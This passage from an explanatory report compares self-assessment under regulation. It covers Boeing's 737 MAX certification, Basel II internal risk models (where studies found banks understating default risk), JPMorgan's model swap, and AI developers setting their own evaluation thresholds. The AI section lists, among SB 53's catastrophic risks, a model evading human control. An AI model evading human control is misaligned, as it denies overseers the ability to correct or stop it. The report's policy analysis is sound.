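Some victims' families challenged the deal, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that prosecutors had consulted the families properly and that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. The court refused a rehearing in May 2026, and its ruling took effect on 18 June. By September, payments were about to start from a $444.5 million fund for the victims' estates (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*).

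The criminal case therefore ended without a trial of Boeing. According to *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026), Boeing accepted in a separate court hearing that it was 100% responsible for the Ethiopian Airlines crash. That admission did not settle whether anyone deceived the FAA.

### Was delegation the cause?

If Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, as the Inspector General found, the process could approve an unsafe aircraft without anyone breaking its rules. The House staff draw the same conclusion, and regard the crash of a compliant aircraft as proof that the system needs repair. But much of the failure would have happened without delegation. An FAA engineer making the finding would have started from the same guidance on pilot reaction times and the same incomplete documents. The FAA also kept approval of the flight control system, including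 MCAS, for several years before delegating it, and missed the problem during that time.

The prosecutors' account makes delegation look even less important. The FAA had not delegated the decision on pilot training. If Boeing's pilots deceived the officials who made it, they could do so because those officials depended on the company for their facts. A government that kept every decision for itself could be misled in the same way. AI oversight faces this risk too, because developers also produce most of the evidence.

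Deception can explain only part of the failure. It helps explain why pilots knew so little about MCAS, but the system's reliance on a single sensor and its hazard rating of "major" came from Boeing's engineering analysis, which the FAA accepted. If FAA flight-test staff knew about the stronger version of MCAS and their colleagues in training did not, the FAA's own poor communication was also part of the failure. The Inspector General's other open recommendation is for written procedures and documented approvals in the Aircraft Evaluation Group.

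The conduct of Boeing's authorized representatives is the best evidence against delegation. In 2013, one agreed to a description of MCAS designed to attract less scrutiny. In 2016, one identified the faults that later brought down both aircraft but raised them only inside Boeing. An FAA engineer with the same doubts would have been raising them inside the agency that could refuse approval.

The FAA might not have acted, given the House staff's examples of managers overruling their own experts. Still, delegation probably made the error harder to catch, though it did not cause the error. The error was an optimistic assumption about pilots that Boeing had reason to doubt and the FAA never tested.

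## How Basel II turned a bank's risk estimates into its capital requirement

Boeing's rating of an MCAS failure determined how much the company had to prove to the FAA. In banking, a company's estimate of its own risk can have a more direct effect, because supervisors let the bank enter it into a formula that sets its capital requirement. Under the Basel II accord of 2004, a bank that halved its estimate of a borrower's chance of default could cut the capital it had to hold against a typical loan by about a quarter.

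Banks prefer to hold less capital because they can use the freed money for profitable business. Weber describes a capital requirement as both a buffer against losses and a tax on riskier business. The tax works only if the regulator can tell which business is riskier.

### One weight for every company

The first Basel accord, set out in the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), had only five risk weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. A bank multiplied the value of each asset by its weight and needed capital of at least 8% of the total. The committee deliberately kept the system simple and admitted to "broad-brush judgements". Corporate loans had a weight of 100%, so a loan of 100 million required 8 million of capital whether the borrower was financially strong or close to bankruptcy.

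The largest banks were meanwhile doing much finer calculations for their own use. In *The Role of Capital in Optimal Banking Supervision and Regulation*, a speech given as chairman of the US Federal Reserve, Greenspan (1998) said that the capital these banks assigned to individual corporate loans ranged from less than 1% to well over 30%. If a bank thought a loan needed 2%, the 8% rule made it hold four times as much. It could avoid this through securitisation, pooling loans and selling claims on the pool to investors. If it thought a loan needed 20%, the loan was worth keeping, because the rule required only 8%. The accord therefore gave banks a reason to sell their safest loans and keep the riskiest.

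Greenspan saw some benefit in this, since it let banks stay in safe lines of business that the 8% rule would otherwise have made unprofitable. He was more worried that the official ratios had become misleading. A bank that needed 15% capital by its own analysis could hold 12% and still count as well capitalised. He thought adding layers of arbitrary rules would make things worse, and wanted regulators to use the banks' own methods where they could.

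### Value-at-risk and the 1996 amendment

Regulators had already started basing capital requirements for trading on banks' own risk estimates. In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard method for measuring market risk, the risk of losing money when market prices move. Banks objected that their own models were more accurate and that they would have to do the same calculation twice.

Most of those models estimated value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% is 10 million, it expects to lose more than 10 million on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. VaR does not measure how far losses on those days will exceed 10 million. A common way to calculate VaR is to apply past price movements to the bank's current portfolio, rank the resulting gains and losses, and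 take the loss at the chosen percentile.

The Basel Committee tested banks' models before accepting them. Its *An Internal Model-Based Approach to Market Risk Capital Requirements* (1995) describes how 15 banks calculated the VaR of an identical portfolio of about 350 positions. Their answers differed widely, partly because of ambiguities in entering the portfolio and differences in how banks modelled options. Even after allowing for these, only slightly more than half of the answers were close together. One cause of the remaining spread was that some banks used a few months of price history and others several years. The committee still found its study "sufficiently reassuring" to go ahead with accepting the models, and used it to decide which settings to fix for all banks.

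The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) gives the rules. Banks had to calculate VaR at 99% confidence over ten trading days, using at least a year of price history. The capital requirement was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR over the previous 60 business days. A bank with a steady one-day VaR of 10 million could multiply it by the square root of ten to get a ten-day VaR of about 32 million. Its requirement would then be three times that, or about 95 million.

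Many banks said multiplying by three was excessive. The committee kept the multiplier, partly because extreme price movements are more common than many models assume and past patterns can change abruptly. It let a bank's model determine the requirement, but only with a large and fairly crude safety margin.

### What the bank supplies and what the regulator fixes

Loans are harder to model than trading positions. *Basel III C*, a Yale case study (McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick, 2014), explains the difference through two models that J.P. Morgan released in the 1990s. The market-risk model could use abundant daily prices, but data for the credit model were sparse because banks rarely trade loans and most borrowers don't default. Greenspan cited similar doubts about credit models from Federal Reserve economists.

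In June 1999 the Basel Committee proposed a compromise. Sophisticated banks could use their internal credit ratings, and full models of a loan portfolio might follow later. Basel II adopted this as the internal ratings-based approach, and the Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2006) combined it with the 1996 trading rules in one document. Under this approach, a bank's estimates go into a formula that the regulator has fixed. There are four inputs:

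- Probability of default (PD) is the estimated chance that the borrower fails to repay within a year.
- Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank would not recover after a default. The bank has to estimate it for an economic downturn if losses would be higher then.
- Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would owe at that point, including whatever it would probably draw from an unused credit line.
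- Effective maturity (M) is roughly how many years the loan has left to run.

For corporate loans, Basel II had two versions of the approach. In the foundation version, the bank estimated PD and generally used the regulator's figures for everything else, including a standard maturity of 2.5 years. In the advanced version, the bank supplied all four inputs. For retail lending, such as mortgages and credit cards, banks always supplied their own PD, LGD and EAD. Banks without approval for internal ratings used the standardised approach, in which a company's risk weight depended on its rating from an outside agency and ranged from 20% to 150%.

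### The formula

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the formula for corporate loans. Split into parts, it is:

K = LGD × [N(z) − PD] × A

z = G(PD) / √(1 − R) + √(R / (1 − R)) × G(0.999)

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

A = [1 + (M − 2.5) × b] / (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)^2

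Here K is the capital requirement as a share of the exposure. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a point on the bell curve into a probability, and G does the reverse. R is the asset correlation, which measures how strongly the borrower's fortunes depend on the economy. The weight w rises from 0 to 1 as PD rises, so R falls from 24% for the safest borrowers to 12% for the riskiest. A adjusts for maturity, and b controls how quickly that adjustment grows with the length of the loan. The constant e is about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm.

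The formula separates expected loss from unexpected loss. If 1% of borrowers default each year and the bank loses 45% of what each defaulter owes, it loses 0.45% of its lending in an average year. Banks cover this expected loss through interest rates and provisions (money set aside for bad loans). Capital is meant to cover unexpected loss, the amount by which losses in a much worse year exceed that average.

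The formula estimates how bad such a year could be by treating a borrower as defaulting when the value of its assets falls below a threshold. G(PD) gives the threshold that matches the bank's estimate for normal conditions. The rest of z shifts that threshold to represent an economy so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse, and N(z) converts the shifted threshold back into a default rate. Multiplying by LGD gives the loss in that year, and subtracting the expected loss leaves the amount that capital must cover.

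The 0.999 is the 99.9% confidence level. It makes the requirement a form of VaR, measured over a year instead of ten days. The committee set the level this high partly to protect against errors in the banks' own estimates.

It also wanted a loan's capital requirement to depend only on that loan, because taking account of each bank's whole portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. The formula therefore assumes a well-diversified bank. A bank that lends mostly to one industry has the same requirement for a given loan, and its supervisor has to deal with the extra risk separately.

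### One loan, two estimates

Suppose a bank lends 100 million to a large company, with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. The table shows the calculation, with rounded figures, for two estimates of PD.

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Asset correlation, R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the one-in-a-thousand year, N(z) | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year, LGD × N(z) | 6.31% | 4.40% |
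| Expected loss, LGD × PD | 0.45% | 0.23% |
| Loss that capital must cover | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| Maturity adjustment, A | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital requirement, K | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight, 12.5 × K | 92.3% | 69.6% |
| Capital for the loan | 7.39 million | 5.57 million |

Multiplying by 12.5 cancels the 8% that the rules apply afterwards, so the capital is K times the exposure. The risk weights match those in the annex to Basel II reproduced as *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). The committee also planned to multiply the results by a scaling factor, which it then put at 1.06, to keep total capital in the banking system roughly unchanged. That would raise both amounts by 6%.

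Both columns describe the same loan, borrower and contract, but the lower PD estimate reduces the bank's required capital by 1.8 million. The 7.39 million required for the loan at a PD of 1% could support about a third more lending at a PD of 0.5%.

LGD has a stronger effect than PD because K is proportional to it. In the corporate example, halving PD lowers the requirement by a quarter, while halving LGD would lower it by half. In the annex's figures for mortgages with a PD of 1%, cutting LGD from 45% to 25% cuts the risk weight from 56.4% to 31.3%. LGD estimates are also harder to check, since the only evidence comes from borrowers who have defaulted.

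The 99.9% confidence level offers only partial protection against a wrong estimate. Suppose the true PD is 1% but the bank enters 0.5%. Under the formula's assumptions, and leaving aside the maturity adjustment, losses would exceed the bank's capital and provisions about once in 250 years instead of once in 1,000.

### What a bank had to show

A bank needed its supervisor's explicit approval to use its own estimates, and afterwards had to keep meeting the conditions in the Basel Committee's *The First Pillar*, the part of the accord on minimum capital. The bank had to sort its corporate borrowers into at least seven grades, plus one for those already in default, and estimate the probability of default for each grade. All banks had to use the same basic definition of default, which generally covered any borrower more than 90 days late on a significant payment or unlikely to pay in full. A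 bank that used an outside supplier's model still had to document it, even if the supplier kept the model's workings secret.

A bank needed at least five years of data to estimate PD, and at least seven years, ideally covering a full economic cycle, to estimate LGD and EAD on corporate loans. It also had to add a margin of conservatism to its estimates, with a larger margin where the data were poorer. These rules were meant to prevent banks from treating a few good years as normal.

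Five years is a short period for measuring something as rare as corporate default. In a grade with 200 borrowers, a PD of 1% means about ten defaults in five years, and a PD of 0.5% means about five. A calm economy could easily make a 1% grade look like a 0.5% grade. When the system started, national supervisors could accept just two years of data, so a bank that joined at the end of 2006 might have based its PDs on the boom just before the financial crisis. Banks also had to run stress tests, but they chose the tests themselves, subject to the supervisor's review, and they only had to consider a mild recession, such as two consecutive quarters of zero growth.

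Another condition, which bankers call the "use test", required a bank's ratings and estimates to play an essential part in how it approved loans, managed risk and allocated capital internally. The bank had to have used a broadly suitable rating system for at least three years before approval, and it could not build one just to satisfy its supervisor. Underestimating risk should hurt a bank that runs its business on the same ratings it uses for its capital requirement, because it will lend too cheaply to borrowers who then default. Supervisors could therefore hope to get honest estimates without checking every loan.

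This protection had gaps. A bank could use different estimates internally and for its capital requirement if it documented the difference and showed that it was reasonable. A bank also has less incentive to estimate honestly because it saves capital immediately, while the bad loans may take years to appear. Loan officers may want a low PD as much as the bank's capital managers do.

To deal with that, Basel II required that someone who did not directly stand to benefit from the loan assign or approve each corporate rating. It also required a separate credit risk unit to run the rating system and internal auditors to review it every year. But like the members of Boeing's ODA unit, these people worked for the company whose costs depended on their findings.

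A bank that stopped meeting the conditions had to give its supervisor a plan to comply again or show that the lapse did not matter. Otherwise the supervisor would reconsider the bank's approval, and could demand more capital in the meantime. A bank also had to extend the approach across its whole business over time and could not normally go back to the simpler rules. This made it harder for a bank to use models only where they lowered its capital requirement.

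### The case for internal models

The Basel Committee's *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001) gave two main reasons for relying on banks' own assessments. One was that the capital requirement would follow risk more closely. In the annex's figures for corporate loans with the same LGD and maturity as above, the capital for a 100 million loan rises from about 1.2 million at a PD of 0.03% to about 19 million at a PD of 20%. Under Basel I it was 8 million in both cases. A bank would have much less reason to sell a safe loan if that loan required less capital.

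The other reason was that banks would have an incentive to keep improving their risk management. McNamara and colleagues explain that regulators worry a bank will treat meeting the official requirement as enough and neglect its own systems. Internal models typically produced lower requirements than the standard approach, so a bank that invested in better systems could expect to need less capital. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, whom they quote, called the result "a subsidy to complexity" and thought it made risk harder to monitor.

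A bank could also lower its capital requirement by underestimating its risk, and the committee knew this. Its 1995 paper warned against creating a bias towards less rigorous assumptions, and Basel II included temporary floors that stopped a bank's requirement from falling below 95% of the Basel I amount in the first year, 90% in the second and 80% in the third. The committee agreed on a permanent output floor only after the financial crisis, by which time researchers had found signs that some banks were understating their risks.

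The case for using models is stronger in trading than in lending. A supervisor can compare a trading model's forecasts with about 250 days of results a year. A rating grade with 200 corporate borrowers may have only one or two defaults in a year, too few to show whether their probability of default was 1% or 0.5%.

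## What banks did when their own models set the requirement

After the financial crisis, economists pooled several years of records from many banks, which let them check the banks' risk estimates better than a supervisor looking at one bank could. They found that the estimates tended to be low when a low estimate reduced the capital a bank had to hold. It is harder to establish how much of this was deliberate.

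A fall in a bank's risk weights does not by itself show why they fell. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) followed 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010. After a supervisor approved a bank's models, its risk-weighted assets fell on average from about 51.5% of its total assets to 48.6%. That was enough to raise the average bank's capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital. The bank might have moved its money into safer assets, or its models might have corrected Basel I's crude weights, which required too much capital for some loans. The Basel Committee had hoped for both. But the models might also have contained honest errors, or the bank might have chosen assumptions that lowered the requirement.

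### Loans that counted and loans that didn't

The way Germany introduced Basel II in 2007 came close to an experiment. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 chose to use their own models, and these large banks accounted for about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, over as long as five years. During that period, a bank's own estimate of the borrower's probability of default (PD) determined the capital requirement for some of its corporate loans. Its other corporate loans were still under the standard rules, which gave almost every company a risk weight of 100% regardless of the bank's estimate. The banks reported PDs for both kinds of loan.

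Between 2008 and 2012, banks' average estimated probability of default (PD) was 1.8% for loans under their own models and 2.6% for loans still under the standard rules. But the loans under models defaulted more often, at 2.1% to 3.0% a year against 1.9% to 2.6% for the others. The PDs for loans under the standard rules, which did not affect capital requirements, were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards, while the PDs for loans under models, which did affect them, were too low in all five years.

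The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, where one bank's loan was already under an approved model and the other's was still waiting to move to one. A PD describes the company and not the loan, so both banks were estimating the same number. The PDs that counted towards capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not yet count. For a company with the median PD of 0.38%, correcting an error of that size would raise the required capital from 5.2% of the loan to about 6%.

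The order of approval is unlikely to explain this, because supervisors approved the better models first. The approved models ranked borrowers well and were slightly better at predicting which companies would default, but they underestimated the overall level of default risk.

Banks also understated PDs most where doing so saved the most capital. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in PD saves more capital for a safe borrower than the same cut does for a risky one. Behn and colleagues split the loans covered by banks' models into four equal groups by reported PD. The last two columns show the capital needed for an unsecured loan of 100.

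| Reported PD | Actual defaults, as a multiple of reported PD | Capital using reported PDs | Capital using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Using actual default rates would have added about €34.7 billion to the banks' requirements, an increase of 76% for the unsecured part of these loans. This rough figure may be too high, because a PD should average over good years and bad, and the period included a recession. But the recession can't explain why the same banks' other estimates were accurate, or why the gap between the two groups was still a full percentage point in 2012, well into the recovery.

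### Whether the banks knew

Banks also judge risk when they set interest rates, which don't affect their capital requirements. Behn and colleagues found that the loans with the lower PDs carried higher interest, 8.8% on average against 7.9%. The pattern held even for loans to the same company in the same year. Banks seem to have charged for risk that they did not report. The register doesn't record interest rates, so the economists worked them out from repayments and company accounts, which they could do for only a small part of the sample.

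Reported PDs could be too low on average over thousands of loans even if no bank shaded a number. Suppose three banks honestly put a company's PD at 0.4%, 0.6% and 0.8%. The most optimistic bank will probably offer the best terms and win the loan, so the register records its 0.4%. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened to some extent. But a bank that won business through optimism should have charged less interest, and these banks charged more.

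Most of the understatement came from new loans. Estimated default probabilities (PDs) on loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than PDs on loans made in the year before it. Loans under the standard rules showed no such difference. PDs on existing loans didn't fall suddenly when the loans moved to the new approach, a change that a supervisor would probably have noticed.

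A bank could not alter an approved model without permission, but it controlled some of the inputs, which can include judgements about a company's management or competitive position. A loan officer who hears that a borrower is about to lose its main customer can leave that out, and no one reading the file would know. Behn and colleagues say their paper is about banks using the discretion the rules gave them, not about outright fraud.

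Under the advanced version of the approach, where banks supplied more of the inputs themselves, risk weights were lower and losses were higher than under the foundation version. This is evidence against blaming rigid rules, since in that case banks with more freedom should have done better.

### Banks that were short of capital

A bank close to its minimum capital requirement gains more from a low risk estimate than a bank with capital to spare. If banks were understating risk to save capital, those with the least to spare should have done it most.

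Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, tested this on large American loans that several banks make jointly. Regulators collect each participating bank's own PD for the borrower, so the banks can be compared on the same loan. The data cover 15 very large banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. The paper compared each bank's PD with the median PD reported for that loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's 69% above it.

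Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default (PDs). For each percentage point decrease in a bank's Tier 1 capital ratio, which is its core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, its PDs were about 0.07 percentage points lower. The gap in PDs between a poorly capitalized bank and a well-capitalized one could reach one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted assets by a third.

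They then worked through other explanations:

- A bank with poor modellers would make errors in both directions, and these errors went one way.
- Low PDs raise a bank's capital ratio, so cause and effect running backwards would have linked low PDs to strong banks.
- Some banks might simply be bolder, lending more against less capital and worrying less about risk. But the link remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time.
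- A choosy bank might join only the loans it felt optimistic about. To limit this, they looked at newly made loans where the bank was the lead lender and so had less choice about taking part. The link was stronger there.

The link was also stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less, than for public ones. The PDs of low-capital banks explained less of the interest those banks charged, so the banks seem to have priced loans using information they left out of their PDs. The version published in 2018 as *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* reaches the same conclusions.

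Comparing banks' estimates with the median shows which are lower than the others, but not which are right. Some of the 15 banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements. Plosser and Santos think these banks still had a reason to choose favourable methods, but a weaker one.

The two groups of economists also drew different predictions from the shape of the Basel formula. Behn and colleagues expected the most understatement for safe companies, because a small change in their PD saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos expected more for risky companies, because a bank must change their PD further to save the same amount. Both found what they predicted. The results need not conflict, since the studies measured different things, but each is weaker evidence for the incentive to save capital because that incentive can explain either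 pattern. The link with scarce capital is better evidence, since both studies found it and it is hard to see how the opposite result could have supported the theory.

Mariathasan and Merrouche also found that risk weights fell after regulators approved banks' internal models, and that the fall was concentrated among weakly capitalised banks. They tested each of the other possible causes against the data.

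To check whether banks had moved into safer assets, the study controlled for the types of loan each bank held. Few banks report this detail, so the sample shrank to 148 yearly observations, and in one version the average effect was no longer statistically significant. The effect remained significant among weakly capitalised banks.

Among banks that failed or needed a rescue in 2007–10, those that had not adopted internal models reported rising risk beforehand. Those that had adopted them reported no rise, and weakly capitalised adopters reported a fall, although better measurement should have shown the trouble coming.

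Honest error was the hardest cause to exclude. Mariathasan and Merrouche found that the fall was smaller in countries with strict outside audits and larger where supervisors had many model-using banks to oversee. They argue that innocent mistakes shouldn't depend on who is watching, but a good auditor catches honest mistakes too. They also found no more bad loans at weak banks after approval, which suggests that the models were not worse at spotting risk. As they admit, weak banks may just have been slower to classify loans as bad.

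### One portfolio, many answers

In 2013, regulators on the Basel Committee published two exercises in which banks used their own models to assess identical trading portfolios, so any differences in the results had to come from the method. McNamara and colleagues summarise both. In the first, 15 banks assessed the risk of 26 hypothetical portfolios, mostly made up of simple products. For the most diversified portfolio, the banks' models produced capital requirements ranging from €13.4 million to €34.2 million. In the second, 17 banks assessed more complex products, and the results for one diversified portfolio ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million.

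As in the committee's 1995 test, one cause was that some banks fed their models a longer price history than others.

These portfolios were imaginary, so no bank saved any capital on them. The exercises show how much freedom a bank has to choose its answer within the rules, but not whether it used that freedom to its advantage.

The results for lending were more reassuring. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) used data from more than 100 major banks and found that most of the variation in their average risk weights reflected differences in the assets they held. A bank that lends mostly on mortgages, for example, should have a lower average than one that lends to small companies. The committee also asked 32 banks to rate the same governments, banks and companies. The 32 banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others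 but not on how risky each borrower was. For the most extreme banks, this disagreement could move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points, though most banks were much closer together.

Some banks were too cautious, which counts against manipulation as a general explanation, since a bank gains nothing by overstating its risk. The committee pointed to more ordinary causes, such as a shortage of data on borrowers that rarely default. Differences between national supervisors also contributed. Banks' risk estimates agreed most for companies and least for governments.

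McNamara and colleagues also describe a similar exercise that the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, ran in 2013 with 35 banks from 13 countries. The regulator found significant variation, and traced it partly to how banks defined default, how finely they divided their rating grades and how little data they had. The European Central Bank began its own review of banks' models in 2016, according to Finadium, a financial research firm.

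Two other studies of shared American loans suggest mixed causes. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large banks and found that their PDs differed substantially, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link the disagreement to differences in credit models and private information as well as to incentives. They also found that lenders charged more for loans they disagreed about, after allowing for the borrower's risk. Some of the spread in PDs is therefore real uncertainty about the borrower, which would exist even if PDs did not affect capital requirements.

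### A new model at JPMorgan

Documents can sometimes show what people intended, which statistics can't. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. The press called the trader responsible the London Whale because his bets were big enough to move the market. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a bipartisan report of about 300 pages on the losses in March 2013.

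JPMorgan limited the portfolio's value-at-risk (VaR). By January 2012 the portfolio was losing money and had exceeded that limit. The bank could have reduced its positions, but it brought in a new VaR model that showed much less risk in the same portfolio. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* (2013) reported that approval for the changes went up to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon.

Banks normally run a new model alongside the old one for several months to look for anomalies. According to Demos, an advocacy group that favours tighter financial regulation, JPMorgan skipped this step, and its traders then enlarged their positions. The bank withdrew the model in May 2012, after the losses became public. Four months later it revised its model again, which lowered the whole bank's VaR by 20%, according to *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a digest of the Senate report on the investment site Insider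 Monkey. According to a news story carried by Better Markets, another advocacy group, the portfolio had at least four models between January 2012 and the following year.

JPMorgan gave the impression that a serious error in the model had accidentally made the portfolio look less risky. The critical blog Naked Capitalism had already assumed that the bank knew what it was doing, and took the Senate report as support in *Senate "Whale" Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013). Both could be partly right, because a bank has little reason to look for mistakes in a model that gives it the number it needs.

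JPMorgan sent the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees large US banks, reports showing hundreds of breaches of the bank's risk limits. OCC officials told the Senate hearing that they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. One agreed that the new risk measurements should have been a red flag. The Senate report criticised the agency for failing to investigate the trades properly (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

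JPMorgan had set the limit itself, so its immediate gain was room to keep trading, not a lower capital requirement. But the case shows that a bank can bias its estimates by replacing the model that produces them, without adjusting any of them individually. Comparisons of loans would miss this kind of bias.

### How much of it was manipulation

Thomas Hoenig of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, described the model-based approach as "usually gamed pretty easily", according to Risk.net's *Basel plans modelling curb for billions in credit RWAs*. The Basel Committee found that most of the variation in average risk weights between banks reflects real differences in their assets, which is compatible with some gaming. Behn and colleagues and Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates for the same borrower, which removes most of the real differences, and found a bias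 in what was left. These remaining differences can be a small share of all variation and still matter, because two points on a capital ratio of 10% are a fifth of the bank's capital.

Whether the bias counts as manipulation depends on how much intent that word requires. Mariathasan and Merrouche conclude that part of the fall in risk weights came from strategic modelling. Behn and colleagues do not accuse banks of fraud, although their interest-rate evidence is the strongest sign that banks knew their estimates were low. They also cite similar findings, including Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng's on VaR. There is good evidence for the milder claim that banks tended to choose the lower number where the rules left room for judgement, and did so more when they needed the capital.

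The evidence for blaming the 2008 crisis on banks' models is much weaker. According to GlobalCapital's *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, the rules encouraged banks to hide risk in securities rated triple-A, which led "at least in part" to the crisis. But those ratings came from outside agencies, not from banks' own estimates of default probability. Supervisors began approving the credit models only in 2007, and temporary floors limited how much capital the banks could save at first.

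In *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (2025), Behn, Haselmann and Vig give the models a larger role, arguing that large banks used their discretion to lower their equity and so amplified the risk to the whole system. Their German data can show that from 2008 onwards banks had thinner capital cushions than regulators intended, but not that this caused the crisis. An earlier version of Mariathasan and Merrouche's paper reports more mixed results for the risk weights. Capital ratios that used them predicted bank failures better than a plain ratio of capital to total assets when the risk of a crisis was low, but the plain ratio was more reliable when that risk was high.

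The bias was also weakest where an outsider had something to compare the estimate with. Plosser and Santos found less of it for public companies. Behn and colleagues found weaker results for companies with an outside credit rating, although only 0.1% of the companies in their sample had one. Elsewhere supervisors had little to go on. German supervisors checked hundreds of models one at a time and did not see the interest rates that gave the economists their best clue. Plosser and Santos note that the American rules also specified no penalty for a model that performed badly.

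In the German data, the banks with the most capital, those with ratios above 16.7%, did not understate their borrowers' PDs. They worked under the same formula and had the same freedom as the other banks, and would also have saved capital by reporting less risk, but they didn't need the savings.

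## What AI developers decide for themselves when governments rely on their tests

Even a bank that understated a borrower's risk had to put its estimate into a formula that regulators had written. Frontier AI developers also set many of the rules for assessing their own models. A developer chooses which dangers to test for and how capable a model must be before its abilities count as dangerous. It then judges whether a model has reached that level, whether the safeguards are good enough, and whether a later version needs new tests. It also has much influence over what officials learn about these decisions.

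### What officials have to work with

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements. It announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed in 2024, now work under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so CAISI can measure what a model can do without them. But NIST's announcement mentions only "voluntary product improvements", and a developer that disagrees with CAISI's findings can release the model anyway.

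A second federal arrangement covers only hacking ability. President Trump created it on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told agencies to build a classified test and directed the head of the National Security Agency to decide which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence. Officials finished the details in early August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that they had not published them.

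State law goes further in some respects. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mainly binds developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their test results when they release a model, and report serious incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Illinois has a broadly similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

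The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Its AI Act puts duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to meet those duties. A developer that signs the code still writes its own framework and sets its own risk levels, but it sends the framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and order models off the market.

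### Which dangers count, and where the line falls

For each danger it covers, a developer's safety framework sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards.

SB 53 covers the risk that a model will give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control. The risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The developer decides which abilities could lead to such an incident and how to measure them.

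California's law defines how bad an outcome has to be, much as the FAA's guidance describes a catastrophic failure. The FAA also specifies how rare such a failure must be, whereas California requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and leaves each developer to decide how much risk is too much.

Developers can also change which dangers they track. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and said it would address it through other policies. Three months later the EU's code named harmful manipulation as one of four dangers that every signatory must assess, and OpenAI signed the code. California's definition leaves out manipulation. OpenAI's revised framework also allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully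 raise the overall risk.

Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework without state approval. If the change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could loosen a threshold, release a model that would have crossed the old one, and publish its reasons a few weeks later. The law forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer can openly adopt a weak threshold without misleading anyone.

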